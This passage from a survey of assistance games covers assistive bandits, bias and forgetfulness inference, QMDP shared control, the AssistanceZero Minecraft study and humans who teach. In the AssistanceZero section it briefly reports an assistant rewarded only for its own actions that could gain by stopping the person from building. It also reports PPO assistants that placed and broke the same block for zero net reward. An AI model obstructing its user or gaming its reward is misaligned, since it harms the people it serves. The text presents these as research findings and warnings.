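In all these examples the person knows their own goal and sometimes acts on it badly. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study people who have to find out what they like by trying things. In each round, the person suggests one of N options, or "arms", a word borrowed from slot machines. The AI then picks an arm, which may be a different one, and the person experiences the reward. The AI sees the suggestions but never the rewards. How good each arm is on average does not change, though the person's knowledge of it does. (Goals that themselves change raise further problems.)

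Chan and colleagues measure regret, the total reward a human-AI pair loses compared with always picking the best arm. They call a pair consistent if its average regret per round shrinks to zero. If the person already knows what they like and suggests the best arm more often than any other, the AI can pick the most frequent suggestion, and total regret stays finite however long the game lasts. In an ordinary bandit problem, where the player has to learn from rewards, even the best methods have regret that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

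The same rule can fail when the person is still learning. Suppose someone's usual lunch place is worth 0.6 per visit, and a new one is good (worth 1) on 70 per cent of visits and bad (worth 0) on the rest. The person is a greedy learner, who suggests whichever place has the better average so far, and begins by trying the new one. If that first visit is bad, the person goes back to suggesting the usual place, and by the third round the AI always agrees. Neither goes to the new place again, so the person never learns that it is better. In at least 30 per cent of cases, the pair loses an average of 0.1 per round forever.

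Chan and colleagues prove that a greedy learner and this AI are inconsistent in some bandit problems. The person in the lunch example would have got stuck even without an AI. But a different AI could have helped by occasionally booking each place, less and less often but without ever stopping. The person's averages would then approach the true values, they would come to suggest the better place most often, and the pair would be consistent. To help this way, the AI has to know that the person's early suggestions reflect a lack of experience.

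A person who learns badly may even be easier to help. Suppose each reward is 0 or 1, and someone repeats the last arm if its reward was 1 and otherwise switches to another at random. A person following this "win-stay, lose-shift" rule alone keeps returning to bad arms, so their regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. However, an AI can infer the last reward exactly from each suggestion the person makes. It can therefore run the best known bandit method as if it had seen the rewards itself, and achieve the lowest possible regret.

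Chan and colleagues also prove that for the AI to pick a wrong arm with probability at most f, the person's suggestions must carry at least (1 − f) · log₂N − 1 bits of information about which arm is best. With four arms (N = 4) and f = 0.1, the minimum is 0.8 bits.

They tested all this in simulation, with 50 rounds and four arms that each gave a reward of 0 or 1. For each type of simulated human, they trained a neural network to choose the arms, then paired each network with every type. The table shows how much total reward the AI added or lost compared with the same human alone.

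| How the human learns | AI has the right model | AI assumes a greedy learner with 10% random choices | AI assumes the human knows the best arm but sometimes slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling (picks each arm as often as it seems likely to be best) | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit (favours arms that might be very good) | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
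| Gittins index (near-optimal learner) | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

An AI that ignored the human's learning did harm in four of the five cases. An AI with the right model of the learner helped every learner except the near-optimal one. It did worse than that learner alone, although copying the learner's suggestions would have lost nothing. Chan and colleagues attribute the loss to imperfect training. With the right model, the win-stay, lose-shift learner and its AI had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner. The wrong model doubled the pair's regret.

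Inference can also leave the AI with a less accurate belief than its prior. For three of the five learners, an AI that ignored the human's learning gave the arms' true values a lower probability density after five suggestions than the uniform prior did.

An AI that knows the human is learning can still fail to help if it assumes the wrong learning rule. The greedy learner lost reward with every AI trained for a different type of human, but an AI trained to help the greedy learner also helped the three other imperfect learners. One model may therefore work tolerably for many people, though the simulations give no general way to choose it.

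How far this applies to real people is uncertain. Upper credible limit is the only one of the five rules that Chan and colleagues describe as a model of human behaviour, and it is also the only one for which ignoring learning did no harm. Chan later still held that an AI should allow for human learning, but thought the setting might be too simple to be interesting. He also noted that the paper does not show how to build such learning into a practical algorithm, because the neural network finds its policy by trial and error. He added that even a toy experiment with real human data would have made the paper stronger.

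### Putting the bias in the hidden state

The simulated AIs did well when they had the right human model, but a designer rarely knows which model is right for a given user. The AI can instead treat the unknown part of the human model as one more hidden variable. Let ψ stand for the person's bias. The hidden state becomes (s, θ, ψ), and the belief covers both unknowns:

b′(θ, ψ) ∝ b(θ, ψ) · π_H(a_H | s, θ, ψ).

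In the two-goal example, ψ could be β itself, and the AI would then learn how far to trust the person's actions from how consistent they are. Suppose it starts out thinking β = 3 and β = 0.5 equally likely. After one A, it is 79 per cent sure of the first goal, compared with 95 per cent if β were fixed at 3 and 62 per cent if β were fixed at 0.5. If the person chooses six As and four Bs in total, β = 0.5 becomes about 400 times as likely as β = 3, because a reliable person would rarely switch so often.

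De Peuter and Kaski apply this idea to an assistant that mainly gives advice. It helps a user with an unfamiliar task without knowing their reward function or biases. At each step it suggests an action, and the user either takes it or does something else. In the user model, a person first picks an action by the Boltzmann rule and then compares it with the suggestion. The better the suggestion looks, the more likely they are to switch.

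One of their two tasks is to plan a day trip by choosing from 100 places to visit. About half of the simulated users have an anchoring bias, which makes them refuse to add any place more than 500 metres from their current route. When such a user turns down a distant museum, the assistant cannot tell whether the user dislikes museums or only the distance.

An example with invented numbers shows how the assistant can separate a dislike of museums from anchoring. Suppose it starts with even odds on whether the user likes museums and, independently, on whether they are anchored. A user who isn't anchored accepts a museum with probability 0.9 if they like museums and 0.1 if they don't. An anchored user accepts nearby museums with the same probabilities but refuses all distant ones. After the user refuses a distant museum, an assistant that ignores anchoring puts the probability that they like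 museums at 10 per cent, while one that accounts for anchoring puts it at 37 per cent. The second assistant can then suggest a nearby museum. If the user accepts, the probability that they like museums rises to 84 per cent, and the probability that they are anchored rises to 85 per cent.

This works because the designer has specified what the bias can look like. Anchoring affects only distant places, so the user's responses to nearby ones reveal their taste. De Peuter and Kaski's planning method finds informative suggestions like this by itself. It simulates many possible futures, each with a goal and a bias drawn from the current belief, and chooses the advice that leads to the highest average reward. In their simulations, the assistant identified the anchoring bias with 95 per cent accuracy after two interactions. The planning requires a lot of computation, about ten hours of processor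 time for an average trip.

They ran 75 simulated trips and compared the advisor with assistants that first learned the user's reward function, by watching or by asking questions, and then took over the planning. The advisor produced significantly better trips from the 18th interaction onward. A version that could also change the trip directly was ahead from the eighth interaction. After 11 interactions, the advisor also beat two versions that did not infer the bias, one that ignored anchoring and one that assumed everyone had it.

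In the second task, the user decides how much of three products to make over 50 steps. The bias is a tendency to overestimate or underestimate demand. De Peuter and Kaski ran this task 20 times, with the following average rewards:

| Who decides | What the assistant assumes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| User alone | | 123.7 |
| Assistant, after watching the user for 10 steps | infers goal and bias | 165.6 |
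| User with advice | everyone underestimates demand | 173.3 |
| User with advice | nobody is biased | 175.5 |
| User with advice | everyone overestimates demand | 179.9 |
| User with advice | infers goal and bias | 185.5 |
| Assistant that knows the true reward | | 187.6 |

Inferring the bias helps, but most of the gain comes from the advice. An advisor that wrongly assumes everyone underestimates demand still achieves 80 per cent of the improvement over the user working alone. De Peuter and Kaski suggest this is because users can ignore bad advice, whereas nobody corrects an assistant that acts for them. This protection is weaker for users whose bias makes them accept bad advice.

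All of these users were simulated, and they followed the same kind of model that the assistant used to interpret them. De Peuter and Kaski did not test what happens when that model is wrong, and they think a perfect model of a human is unlikely.

The Bayes-adaptive POMDP of Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski is meant for teams in which the AI acts on its own and the human can override it but incurs a penalty for doing so. De Peuter and Kaski point out that this AI has the reward function from the start, so it only has to infer how its partner thinks.

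### Users who forget

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, also assume that the AI knows the goal, and have it infer how forgetful the user is. Their simulated user walks through a T-shaped maze. An object in the bottom room shows which arm is the right one, and the user has to remember it on the way up. At each step, the user forgets each stored sighting of the object with probability ψ. The user then plans as well as possible with its remaining memories, and has learned to allow for its own forgetfulness.

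Different values of ψ lead to recognisably different behaviour. With perfect memory, the user looks once and walks straight to the goal. At ψ = 0.4, it looks for longer, because a single sighting survives three steps with a probability of only 0.6³, or about 0.22, while at least one of three stored sightings survives with a probability of about 0.52. At ψ = 0.7, it sometimes forgets on the way and goes back to check. With no memory, it doesn't look and picks an arm at random. An observer who expected perfect memory would see these detours as irrational.

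The AI has to estimate both ψ, which stays fixed, and the user's current memory, which changes at every step. Zhu and colleagues keep a set of candidate values for ψ and, for each candidate, a set of simulated memories. When the user moves, a candidate gains weight if a user with that ψ and those memories would probably have made the same move. In one run with a true value of 0.4, the AI took a while to distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, because both lead to similar behaviour. Over many runs, with true values from 0 to 1, the average error after 100 steps was 0.0087, and it had fallen by 90 per cent by step 45.

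Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant that could do nothing, remind the user of what they had seen for a small penalty, or tell them where to go for a larger one. It mostly left users alone when ψ was 0.3 or less, and gave many more hints of both kinds between 0.4 and 0.8. From 0.9 upward it relied more on direct instructions, since these users would forget a reminder almost at once. The results show that the assistant adapts its help to the user, but they come from users who forget in exactly the way the AI models. A real person might go back to the bottom room because they were distracted or curious, and the AI would count the detour as evidence of a poor memory.

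## Choosing actions while the goal is uncertain

An AI usually has to act before it knows what the person wants. It can do something that helps whatever the goal turns out to be, wait for more evidence, ask a question, or try something and see how the person reacts. The assistance POMDP is the problem left for the AI once the designer has fixed the human policy. In it, a single policy covers all of these choices, and the AI compares them by the total reward it expects each to lead to.

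### What a better belief is worth

Let V(s, b) be the most reward the AI can expect from state s if its belief about θ is b. Then

V(s, b) = max over a_R of { Σ b(θ) · R̃(s, θ, a_R) + γ · E[ V(s′, b′) ] }.

The first term is the immediate reward, averaged over the goals the AI still considers possible. The second is the value of the next state together with b′, the belief the AI will hold after seeing the person's next action. An action can therefore be worth taking for what it does now or for what the AI will know afterwards, without a separate bonus for learning.

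*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) uses the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for someone who is still at work and can't answer questions. The following numbers are invented to show how the formula works. The robot considers apple and cherry equally likely. The right pie gives a reward of 10 and the wrong pie gives 0, and each step until the pie is finished subtracts 1 from the reward. Making the dough takes two steps, and making the filling takes one. The person gets home after three steps, and asking them takes one more.

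| Plan | Steps | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Make the dough, then guess the filling | 3 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Wait for the person, ask, then make the whole pie | 7 | 10 − 7 = 3 |
| Make the dough, wait one step, ask, then fill the pie | 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 |

The last plan is best because both pies need the same dough, so the robot can make it before learning which pie the human wants. The robot then waits one step, which makes no progress on the pie but lets the human answer.

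Whether to ask depends on how unsure the robot is. Suppose the dough is ready, the person is home, and the robot gives probability p to the likelier filling. A guess earns 10p − 1, while asking first earns 10 − 2 = 8, so the robot should ask if p is below 0.9 and otherwise guess. If the AI's model of the person is right, an answer obtained without penalty can never lower the expected reward, since the AI could always ignore it. But an answer that would not change any of the AI's actions does not raise the expected reward, however much it reveals about the person.

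If the person doesn't answer questions, the AI can sometimes learn by acting. In the Minecraft building game, suppose the AI thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a wall needs another row of 20 blocks. With the game's reward of +1 or −1 for each placement or break, placing a single block loses 0.2 on average, and placing the whole row loses 4. But suppose the person always breaks a wrong block at once and leaves a right one alone. If the AI places one block and watches before continuing, the team earns 20 when the row belongs there and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 8. The reward doesn't include the person's small effort in breaking a wrong block, so a designer who cares about that effort has to add it.

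An AI can also help in ways that suit many goals, without estimating which goal is right. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes training assistants to increase the person's empowerment, roughly how much the person's actions influence what happens later. It argues that a slightly wrong reward function can lead an assistant to do direct harm. Earlier methods of this kind measured empowerment over only one step, while this one measures it over many. Making dough and clearing the counter would probably count as empowering, since the person could then make either pie more easily. But filling the pie with cherries rules out the apple pie, so an assistant that valued only the person's influence might have little reason to finish the pie, even if it knew which one the person wanted.

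### Learning the reward first

Many systems separate learning from acting by first learning a reward function from human feedback and then optimising it. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly.

Shah and colleagues compare this approach, reward learning, with assistance. In their version of reward learning, the AI asks a fixed number of questions, the person answers, and the AI then chooses a policy for the whole task. Since it will learn nothing more, it can average the possible reward functions,

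R̄(s, a) = Σ b(θ) · R(s, a; θ),

and solve an ordinary MDP with R̄ as the reward instead of a POMDP. In the pie example, though, the robot either does nothing until the person gets home, which earns 3, or skips the question and earns 2.

Shah and colleagues prove that every reward-learning problem of this kind is equivalent to an assistance problem with two phases. In the first phase, the AI only asks questions, the person only answers them, and nothing else in the world changes. In the second, the AI acts and the person gives it no further information. They also prove the converse, that any assistance problem with this structure is equivalent to a reward-learning problem. The two approaches are therefore equivalent if all the communication happens before the AI acts. For example, if the person were at home from the start, an assistant and a reward learner could both ask about the filling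 and then bake, finishing in four steps for a reward of 6.

Outside this special case, an assistant can do things that a reward learner cannot. It can make the dough before asking about the filling, because its plan can depend on an answer it has yet to receive. It can also leave a question until the answer matters. Shah and colleagues' robot needs to know how the person likes to dispose of spoiled food only if the ingredients have gone bad. Suppose there are 20 such problems, each with a 10 per cent chance of coming up, and each question reduces the person's reward by 1. Asking everything in advance reduces it by 20, while asking only when a problem arises reduces it by 2 on average. A reward learner could skip the unlikely questions too, but would then have to guess the person's preference if one of the problems arose. If the person joins in with the baking, an assistant can watch which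 filling they reach for instead of asking.

A designer could instead let a reward learner alternate between asking and acting. This helps, but if the AI optimises the average reward in each acting phase, it still doesn't plan for later answers. The pie robot would make the dough, then fill the pie with its best guess one step before the person walked in.

Continuing to learn during the task also has a practical advantage. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, point out that people often have to supply rewards or demonstrations before training begins, when they are least sure what information would help the AI. When one person explains a task to another, they usually keep communicating while the learner tries it, and the teacher responds to what the learner does.

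Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that RLHF makes language models less likely to ask clarifying questions or hedge, because it trains them to produce single responses that people rate highly. They suggest training on whole conversations instead. Each message would count as an action, the reward parameter would be a description of a task that only the simulated user could see, and another model would judge at the end whether the task was done. A question in the first reply would then be rewarded if it led to a better result five messages later. They sketch this proposal but don't test it.

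However, assistance requires more computation than reward learning. It also needs a model of how people behave throughout the task, whereas a reward learner needs only a model of how they answer its questions. If the pie robot takes the jar of cherries in someone's hand as a request, it will misread people who are just tidying up. Shah and colleagues demonstrate the advantages of assistance in simple environments with simulated people. Their results show what an optimal assistant can do when its human model is correct, but not how often the advantages hold with real users.

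### Acting as if the answer were about to arrive

A reward learner acts as if it will learn nothing more. A common approximation for POMDPs makes the opposite assumption, that the AI will know the goal exactly after its next action. Let Q(s, a_R; θ) be the value of taking action a_R now and acting optimally afterwards for a goal θ that is known. The approximation chooses the action with the highest average,

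Q(s, b, a_R) ≈ Σ b(θ) · Q(s, a_R; θ).

This method is called QMDP because it uses the action values, or Q-values, of the underlying MDPs. It is also called hindsight optimisation because it plans for each goal as if the AI had known that goal all along. The AI solves one MDP for each goal and weights the results by its belief in each goal, so it doesn't have to work out how that belief might change.

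*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) applies this formulation to shared control, in which a person steers a robot arm and the robot adds its own movements. Most earlier systems predicted the user's goal first and helped only once they were confident. If two cups stand close together, the robot may not be confident until the hand has almost reached one of them, when little of the movement is left to assist.

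QMDP can help much earlier. Suppose the hand starts 40 cm in front of a shelf, with one cup 10 cm to the left and another 10 cm to the right, and the robot considers both equally likely. Moving 10 cm straight ahead brings the hand about 9.6 cm closer to either cup. Moving 10 cm directly towards the left cup brings it 10 cm closer to that cup but only 8.5 cm closer to the other, an average of about 9.2 cm. The robot therefore goes straight ahead, then turns towards one cup as the person's steering makes the goal clearer.

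Each object may have several acceptable grasps. Javdani and colleagues treat these as separate targets belonging to one goal, and show how to calculate the goal's value from the values of its targets. The robot can then update its help fast enough to keep up with the user.

QMDP's weakness is that it puts no value on information. In the pie example, suppose the dough is ready, the person is home, the odds are even, and asking them a question carries a penalty of 0.5. Guessing earns 4 and asking earns 7.5. QMDP values waiting at 8, because it assumes that the robot will know the filling after one step and can finish in one more. So the robot waits, and if the person doesn't mention the pie, the numbers are the same at the next step and it waits again. This can repeat indefinitely, with a loss of 1 each time. The QMDP value is never lower than the true one, because knowing the goal can't reduce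 the reward the robot can expect, and here it is high enough that the robot waits instead of asking.

Javdani and colleagues know this and still think the approximation suits shared control. It is quick to compute, and it works well where information is easy to get. Someone steering an arm gives the robot new evidence at every moment, so the robot has little to gain by seeking more. They also see an advantage in not seeking information, since the robot will never work against the user to learn something. A robot that sought information might move the hand away from both cups to see which way the person pulled it back. That could be optimal under a POMDP whose reward doesn't account for the user's annoyance.

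Ten people tested the method in a grasping study, steering the arm towards objects using both QMDP and a standard method that predicts a single goal and blends the user's command with a movement towards it. People finished faster and gave less input with QMDP, but their opinions of the two systems were mixed, and they described a trade-off between speed and staying in control. The robot's objective was to reach the goal efficiently. If people also care about doing the steering themselves, the reward function should include that preference, because better planning can't compensate for omitting it.

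Javdani and colleagues also recruited 23 people for a study of robot-assisted feeding, and applied the same framework to teams in which the human and the robot each do their own part of the work, so the robot has to keep out of the person's way as well as help. Pellegrinelli, Admoni and colleagues (2016), in *Human-Robot Shared Workspace Collaboration via Hindsight Optimization*, tested this with 28 participants sharing a workspace with a robot. Their method led to fewer collisions and less idle time for the person than methods that predict first and then act. Both groups of experiments support acting on the whole belief instead of a single prediction. They provide little evidence about asking or probing, since QMDP does neither on purpose.

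### Why trial and error taught the assistant to do nothing

QMDP requires a solution for every possible goal. That is manageable when the goals are a few cups on a shelf, but in the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues the goal can be any of about 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 goals. The AI also has more than 20,000 actions to choose from, although most are invalid at any given moment, and an episode can last 1,500 steps.

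Some help in this game requires very little knowledge of the goal. Every house with a foundation needs a hole, so an assistant can start digging once the person has marked the outline. But an assistant that guesses at the final decorations will mostly be wrong.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It has a neural network play many episodes and gradually makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The network acted as the assistant and played with a fixed human model that imitated recorded players. The assistant easily learned to build a house it could see, but it contributed nothing when only the human model could see the house.

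They attribute the failure to noise in the reward. The human model places or breaks about 200 blocks in an episode, and each action changes the shared reward, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one block placed by the assistant. Even a sensible guess is sometimes wrong and loses reward. Early in training, when the assistant knows almost nothing about houses, most of its guesses are wrong, so the network learns to stop building before it has learned to predict the house. Some PPO assistants walked around or stood still, while others repeatedly placed and broke the same block, for a net reward of zero.

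Laidlaw and colleagues tried several remedies. They removed the network's memory, rewarded the assistant only for its own actions, and added a training signal for choosing the right type of block. The table shows the results as each change was added to the previous ones, averaged over 1,000 episodes with houses the assistants had never seen.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the human model | Share of the house built by the assistant |
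|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| … rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| … with a signal for the right block type | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search during play | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions reduces the noise, but it also means the assistant and the person no longer share a reward. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this "could be dangerous", because the assistant may gain by preventing the person from acting so that it can take those actions itself. Suppose a house needs 200 blocks and the person would place 120 of them. The shared reward is 200 whoever places them. An assistant rewarded only for its own blocks gets 80 if it cooperates and up to 200 if it keeps the person from building.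 Laidlaw and colleagues don't report that their assistant did this, and it built so little that it had hardly learned to build, but a more capable system with the same reward would have a reason to do it.

The PPO network was also trained to predict the house as a side task, but the best PPO assistant did not use this. Learning to predict the goal was therefore not enough, and the assistant also had to use the predictions to choose its actions.

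### Planning with a predicted person and a predicted goal

Laidlaw and colleagues instead developed AssistanceZero, an algorithm that first learns to make predictions and then uses them to plan. It extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a tree search that simulates possible continuations of the game. AlphaZero is given the rules, so it can compute the position after any move and determine who has won at the end. An assistant can't compute the next state, which depends on the person, or the reward, which depends on θ, so AssistanceZero's network estimates both. The network takes the history h of states and actions as input and has four outputs, called heads.

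| Head | What it predicts | What training compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | which assistant actions are promising | the actions that the search preferred |
| Value | the total reward still to come | the reward that actually followed |
| Reward parameter | the type of block at each location of the finished house | the true house |
| Human action | what the person will do next | what the human model did |

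The assistant never sees the true house while it plays, but the designers know it and can use it as the correct answer in training. This gives the network a much clearer signal than the reward does. When the assistant places a wrong block, the reward indicates only that the block was wrong, whereas the network can learn from the true house what belonged at all 1,100 locations.

For each location, the reward parameter head gives a probability to each of ten block types, including air. That makes 11,000 numbers in all, instead of one for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses, but they can't express how one block depends on another. If the walls are equally likely to be all brick or all wood, the head can only give each wall block a probability of one half of being brick, which would also fit a wall that mixes the two. But each action changes only one block, so these probabilities are enough to estimate the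 action's reward. Once the person places a brick, the network can raise the probability of brick along the whole wall.

To choose an action, AssistanceZero runs a number of simulations from the current history. In each one it repeatedly picks the assistant action with the highest score

Q(h, a_R) + c · π(a_R | h) · √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the action's average value in the simulations so far, π is the policy head's probability for it, n is how often the search has tried it at this point, N is the total number of tries of all actions there, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and the search has tried two actions nine times in total. Placing a block has been tried eight times, with an average value of 0.6 and a policy probability of 0.5, so its score is 0.6 + 0.5 × 3/9, or about 0.77. Digging has been tried once, with a value of 0.5 and a probability of 0.3, and scores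 0.5 + 0.3 × 3/2 = 0.95. The search tries digging next, although its value so far is lower. Since there are so many actions, the search first chooses a type of action, such as placing or breaking, and only then a location and a block type.

The search next draws a human action from the human action head, computes the resulting state, and adds both actions to the history. It estimates the reward by averaging over the predictions of the house. When it reaches a history it has not simulated, it stops, takes the value head's estimate of the remaining reward, and uses the result to update Q for all the actions that led there. After the last simulation, the assistant favours the action the search tried most often.

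Unlike QMDP, AssistanceZero predicts the house anew for every simulated history. If the assistant simulates placing a block at the top of a wall and the human action head predicts that the person might break it, the search continues from a history that contains more information about the wall. Actions that lead to informative reactions can therefore receive a higher value. If the assistant simulates waiting and the predicted person does nothing informative, the prediction of the house stays uncertain. The search runs only 100 simulations per action in training and 20 in the evaluations, so it probably can't follow many such consequences to their end. The value head, which learns from complete episodes, has to estimate the consequences that the search doesn't reach.

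AssistanceZero scores the person's actions after updating its estimate of the goal, but scores the assistant's actions with the earlier estimate. Suppose the network gives a 30 per cent probability that a block belongs at some location, and the simulated person then places one there. Because the person can see the plan, the placement is evidence, and the network may raise the probability to 95 per cent. AssistanceZero uses the new probability to score the person's action, for an expected reward of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The old probability would have given 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, as if the person were building at random. The assistant chooses its own action without seeing the plan, so that action provides no evidence about the house. AssistanceZero therefore scores it with the old probability, which gives the same result on average as the new one, with less noise.

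Training minimises the average over all steps of

L = λ₁ · D(search ‖ policy head) + λ₂ · (predicted value − actual value)² − λ₃ · log p(θ | h) + λ₄ · D(p(θ | h) ‖ p_old(θ | h)) − λ₅ · log p(a_H | h),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The λ₁ term moves the policy head towards the choices of the search, so that later searches start from better suggestions. The λ₂ term corrects the value head. The terms with λ₃ and λ₅ penalise the network for giving a low probability to the true house or to the human model's actual action. For a single block, the penalty is 0.22 if the network gave the right type a probability of 0.8, and 2.3 if it gave it 0.1. These terms have weights of 1 (policy), 0.01 (value), 3 (house) and 1 (human action).

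Laidlaw and colleagues found that the network tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently. The remaining term, the λ₄ term, addresses this by keeping the new prediction close to p_old, the network's prediction when it first collected the data. The term's weight grows from 0 to 30 during training. In a smaller test, the assistant built 25 per cent of the house with this term and 18 per cent without it. Each figure had a margin of error of about 5 points, so the benefit is plausible but not well established. Removing the network's memory had a much clearer effect, reducing the assistant's share to about zero. Without memory, the assistant can see the blocks on the ground but has lost most of the record of how the person put them there.

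### How much it helped the simulated person

AssistanceZero, paired with the same human model as PPO, built 27 per cent of the house. Together they completed about 80 per cent of it, with the human model placing or breaking 158 blocks. Working alone, the human model completed 71 per cent and placed or broke 200 blocks.

More surprisingly, the assistant did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned the search off after training and let the policy head choose every action. The advantage over PPO therefore comes from using search during training, not from extra computation during play. By the end of training, the policy head had learned what it could from the search, so the assistant takes little computation to run. But a designer who inspects the finished policy won't find an explicit plan behind each action.

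Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like today's language models. They tested all three with a human model that combines imitation with planning and builds about as fast as real people. To make the first assistant, they recorded 10,000 episodes of simulated building, deleted the house plans, and trained a network to predict the builder's next action. Like autocomplete, this "pretrained" assistant takes the action it predicts the person will take next whenever it is confident enough. To make the second, they fine-tuned the pretrained network to imitate an experienced human player who had helped people build without seeing the plan.

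| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the human model | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The two assistants differed in their training data as well as their objectives. Laidlaw and colleagues searched 540 combinations of settings for the fine-tuned assistant, but it had only nine recorded episodes of expert help to learn from. AssistanceZero practised for about eight million steps with a simulated person. A fine-tuned assistant with thousands of expert episodes might do much better, but somebody would have to produce them. An assistance game replaces this data with practice, provided the designer has a good enough human model.

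Laidlaw and colleagues did not test full RLHF because people would have had to judge individual actions. More than half of these are usually movements, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up. They argue that fine-tuning alone often performs nearly as well as RLHF in language models, but it is unknown whether this holds in a building game.

### How much it helped real people

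Sixteen people took part in the human study. Each received a different house from the test set and built it five times. They first built it alone for practice, then once each alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant. The researchers balanced the order of these last four builds across participants, since people get faster as they learn a house. They did not tell participants what kind of assistant they were playing with, or whether the assistants differed.

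Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the expert. The 90 per cent confidence intervals extend 0.3 to 0.5 points either way, so AssistanceZero's lead over the fine-tuned assistant is clear even in a group this small. That lead is about three fifths of the gap between the fine-tuned assistant and the expert. Participants also needed significantly fewer placements and breaks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided test).

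Several participants remarked on how the assistant handled corrections. In one case, the assistant built the walls too high, the person broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant broke the rest. Nobody programmed this response. A broken block is evidence about the height of the whole wall, and an assistant that keeps a belief about the house can apply that evidence to blocks the person hasn't touched. The study doesn't show whether the assistant ever placed a block to find out what the person wanted, as the best policy in the wall example would, or guessed wrong and learned from the result.

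## When the human adapts to the AI

In the Minecraft study, a person broke one extra block on a wall and the assistant broke the rest. After seeing this a few times, a person may start breaking single blocks to give the assistant instructions. An AI whose human model describes only how people behaved before they knew the assistant will not recognize these instructions. To see what it loses, a designer has to work out how the person should respond to the AI and how the AI should then interpret the person's actions.

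### A human who knows how the AI will react

Suppose the AI in the paperclip game expects a literal human. It responds to two paperclips with 90 paperclips and to two staples with 90 staples. If the human makes one of each, the AI makes the mixed batch, because a literal human would do this only if θ were exactly 0.5.

Now suppose the human knows all this and has a θ slightly below 0.5. Counting both rounds, the two sensible options are worth

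(0,2): 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ)

(1,1): 1 + 50 = 51.

The two payoffs are equal when θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. The human should make one of each item when θ is between that value and, by symmetry, 51/92, or about 0.554. Someone with θ = 0.49 loses 0.02 on their own two items by making one of each, but this raises the value of the AI's batch from 45.9 to 50.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove their Theorem 3, which states that in some games, the human's best response to an AI that expects expert demonstrations is not to give expert demonstrations. Here, "expert" means a literal human.

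The AI has no reason to change its policy in return. After two staples, its mean estimate of θ is now 0.22 instead of 0.25, and staples are still the best batch. After one of each, the mean is still 0.5. Each player is therefore already giving a best response to the other. The human makes one of each with probability 10/92, and otherwise the team earns 71.5 on average, so the total is

(10/92) × 51 + (82/92) × 71.5 ≈ 69.27.

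The team earns 69.0 when the human is literal, and would earn 69.28 if the AI knew θ. Teaching closes almost all of this small gap. But if the human teaches too much, making one of each whenever θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, the team earns only 68.1, less than with a human who doesn't teach.

### Demonstrations that teach

Teaching matters more when a single demonstration leaves out much of what the person cares about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with simulated humans who steer a robot around a grid for the first half of an episode. The robot then starts from a random square and steers itself. The reward on each square depends on its distance from known points, and θ gives the weight of each point. The robot infers θ with maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method based on the assumption that people take better paths more often.

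The human's exact best response is hard to compute, because the human would have to plan over everything the robot might come to believe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an approximation. Let φ(τ) be the features of a path τ, which here measure how much time it spends near each point, and let φ_θ be the features that the robot expects on average from someone with reward parameter θ. The human picks the path that maximises

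φ(τ) · θ − η · ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

The first term is the reward along the path, and the second is a penalty for looking different from what the robot expects. The number η sets how much reward the human will give up to teach. In one example with two good areas, the teaching human visited both. The expert went straight to the better area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other.

Over 500 random values of θ, the robot lost significantly less reward when it learned from teaching demonstrations than from expert ones, and it estimated the reward function more accurately. Accuracy improved more with three features than with ten, probably because three weights are easier to teach.

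How much the human could teach also depended on how reliable the robot expected them to be. A robot that expects random paths learns nothing from any path. If it expects perfect paths, many values of θ lead to the same path, so the human cannot show the robot which value is correct. The robot lost the least reward when it expected a moderately reliable human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to choose demonstrations that teach quickly. However, their simulated human knew exactly which algorithm the robot was running, and few users have that knowledge.

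### Planning for a person who responds to the plan

In both examples, the human adapts to an AI that stays the same. Malik and colleagues' method, which works backwards from the final step, also lets the AI plan for how the human will respond.

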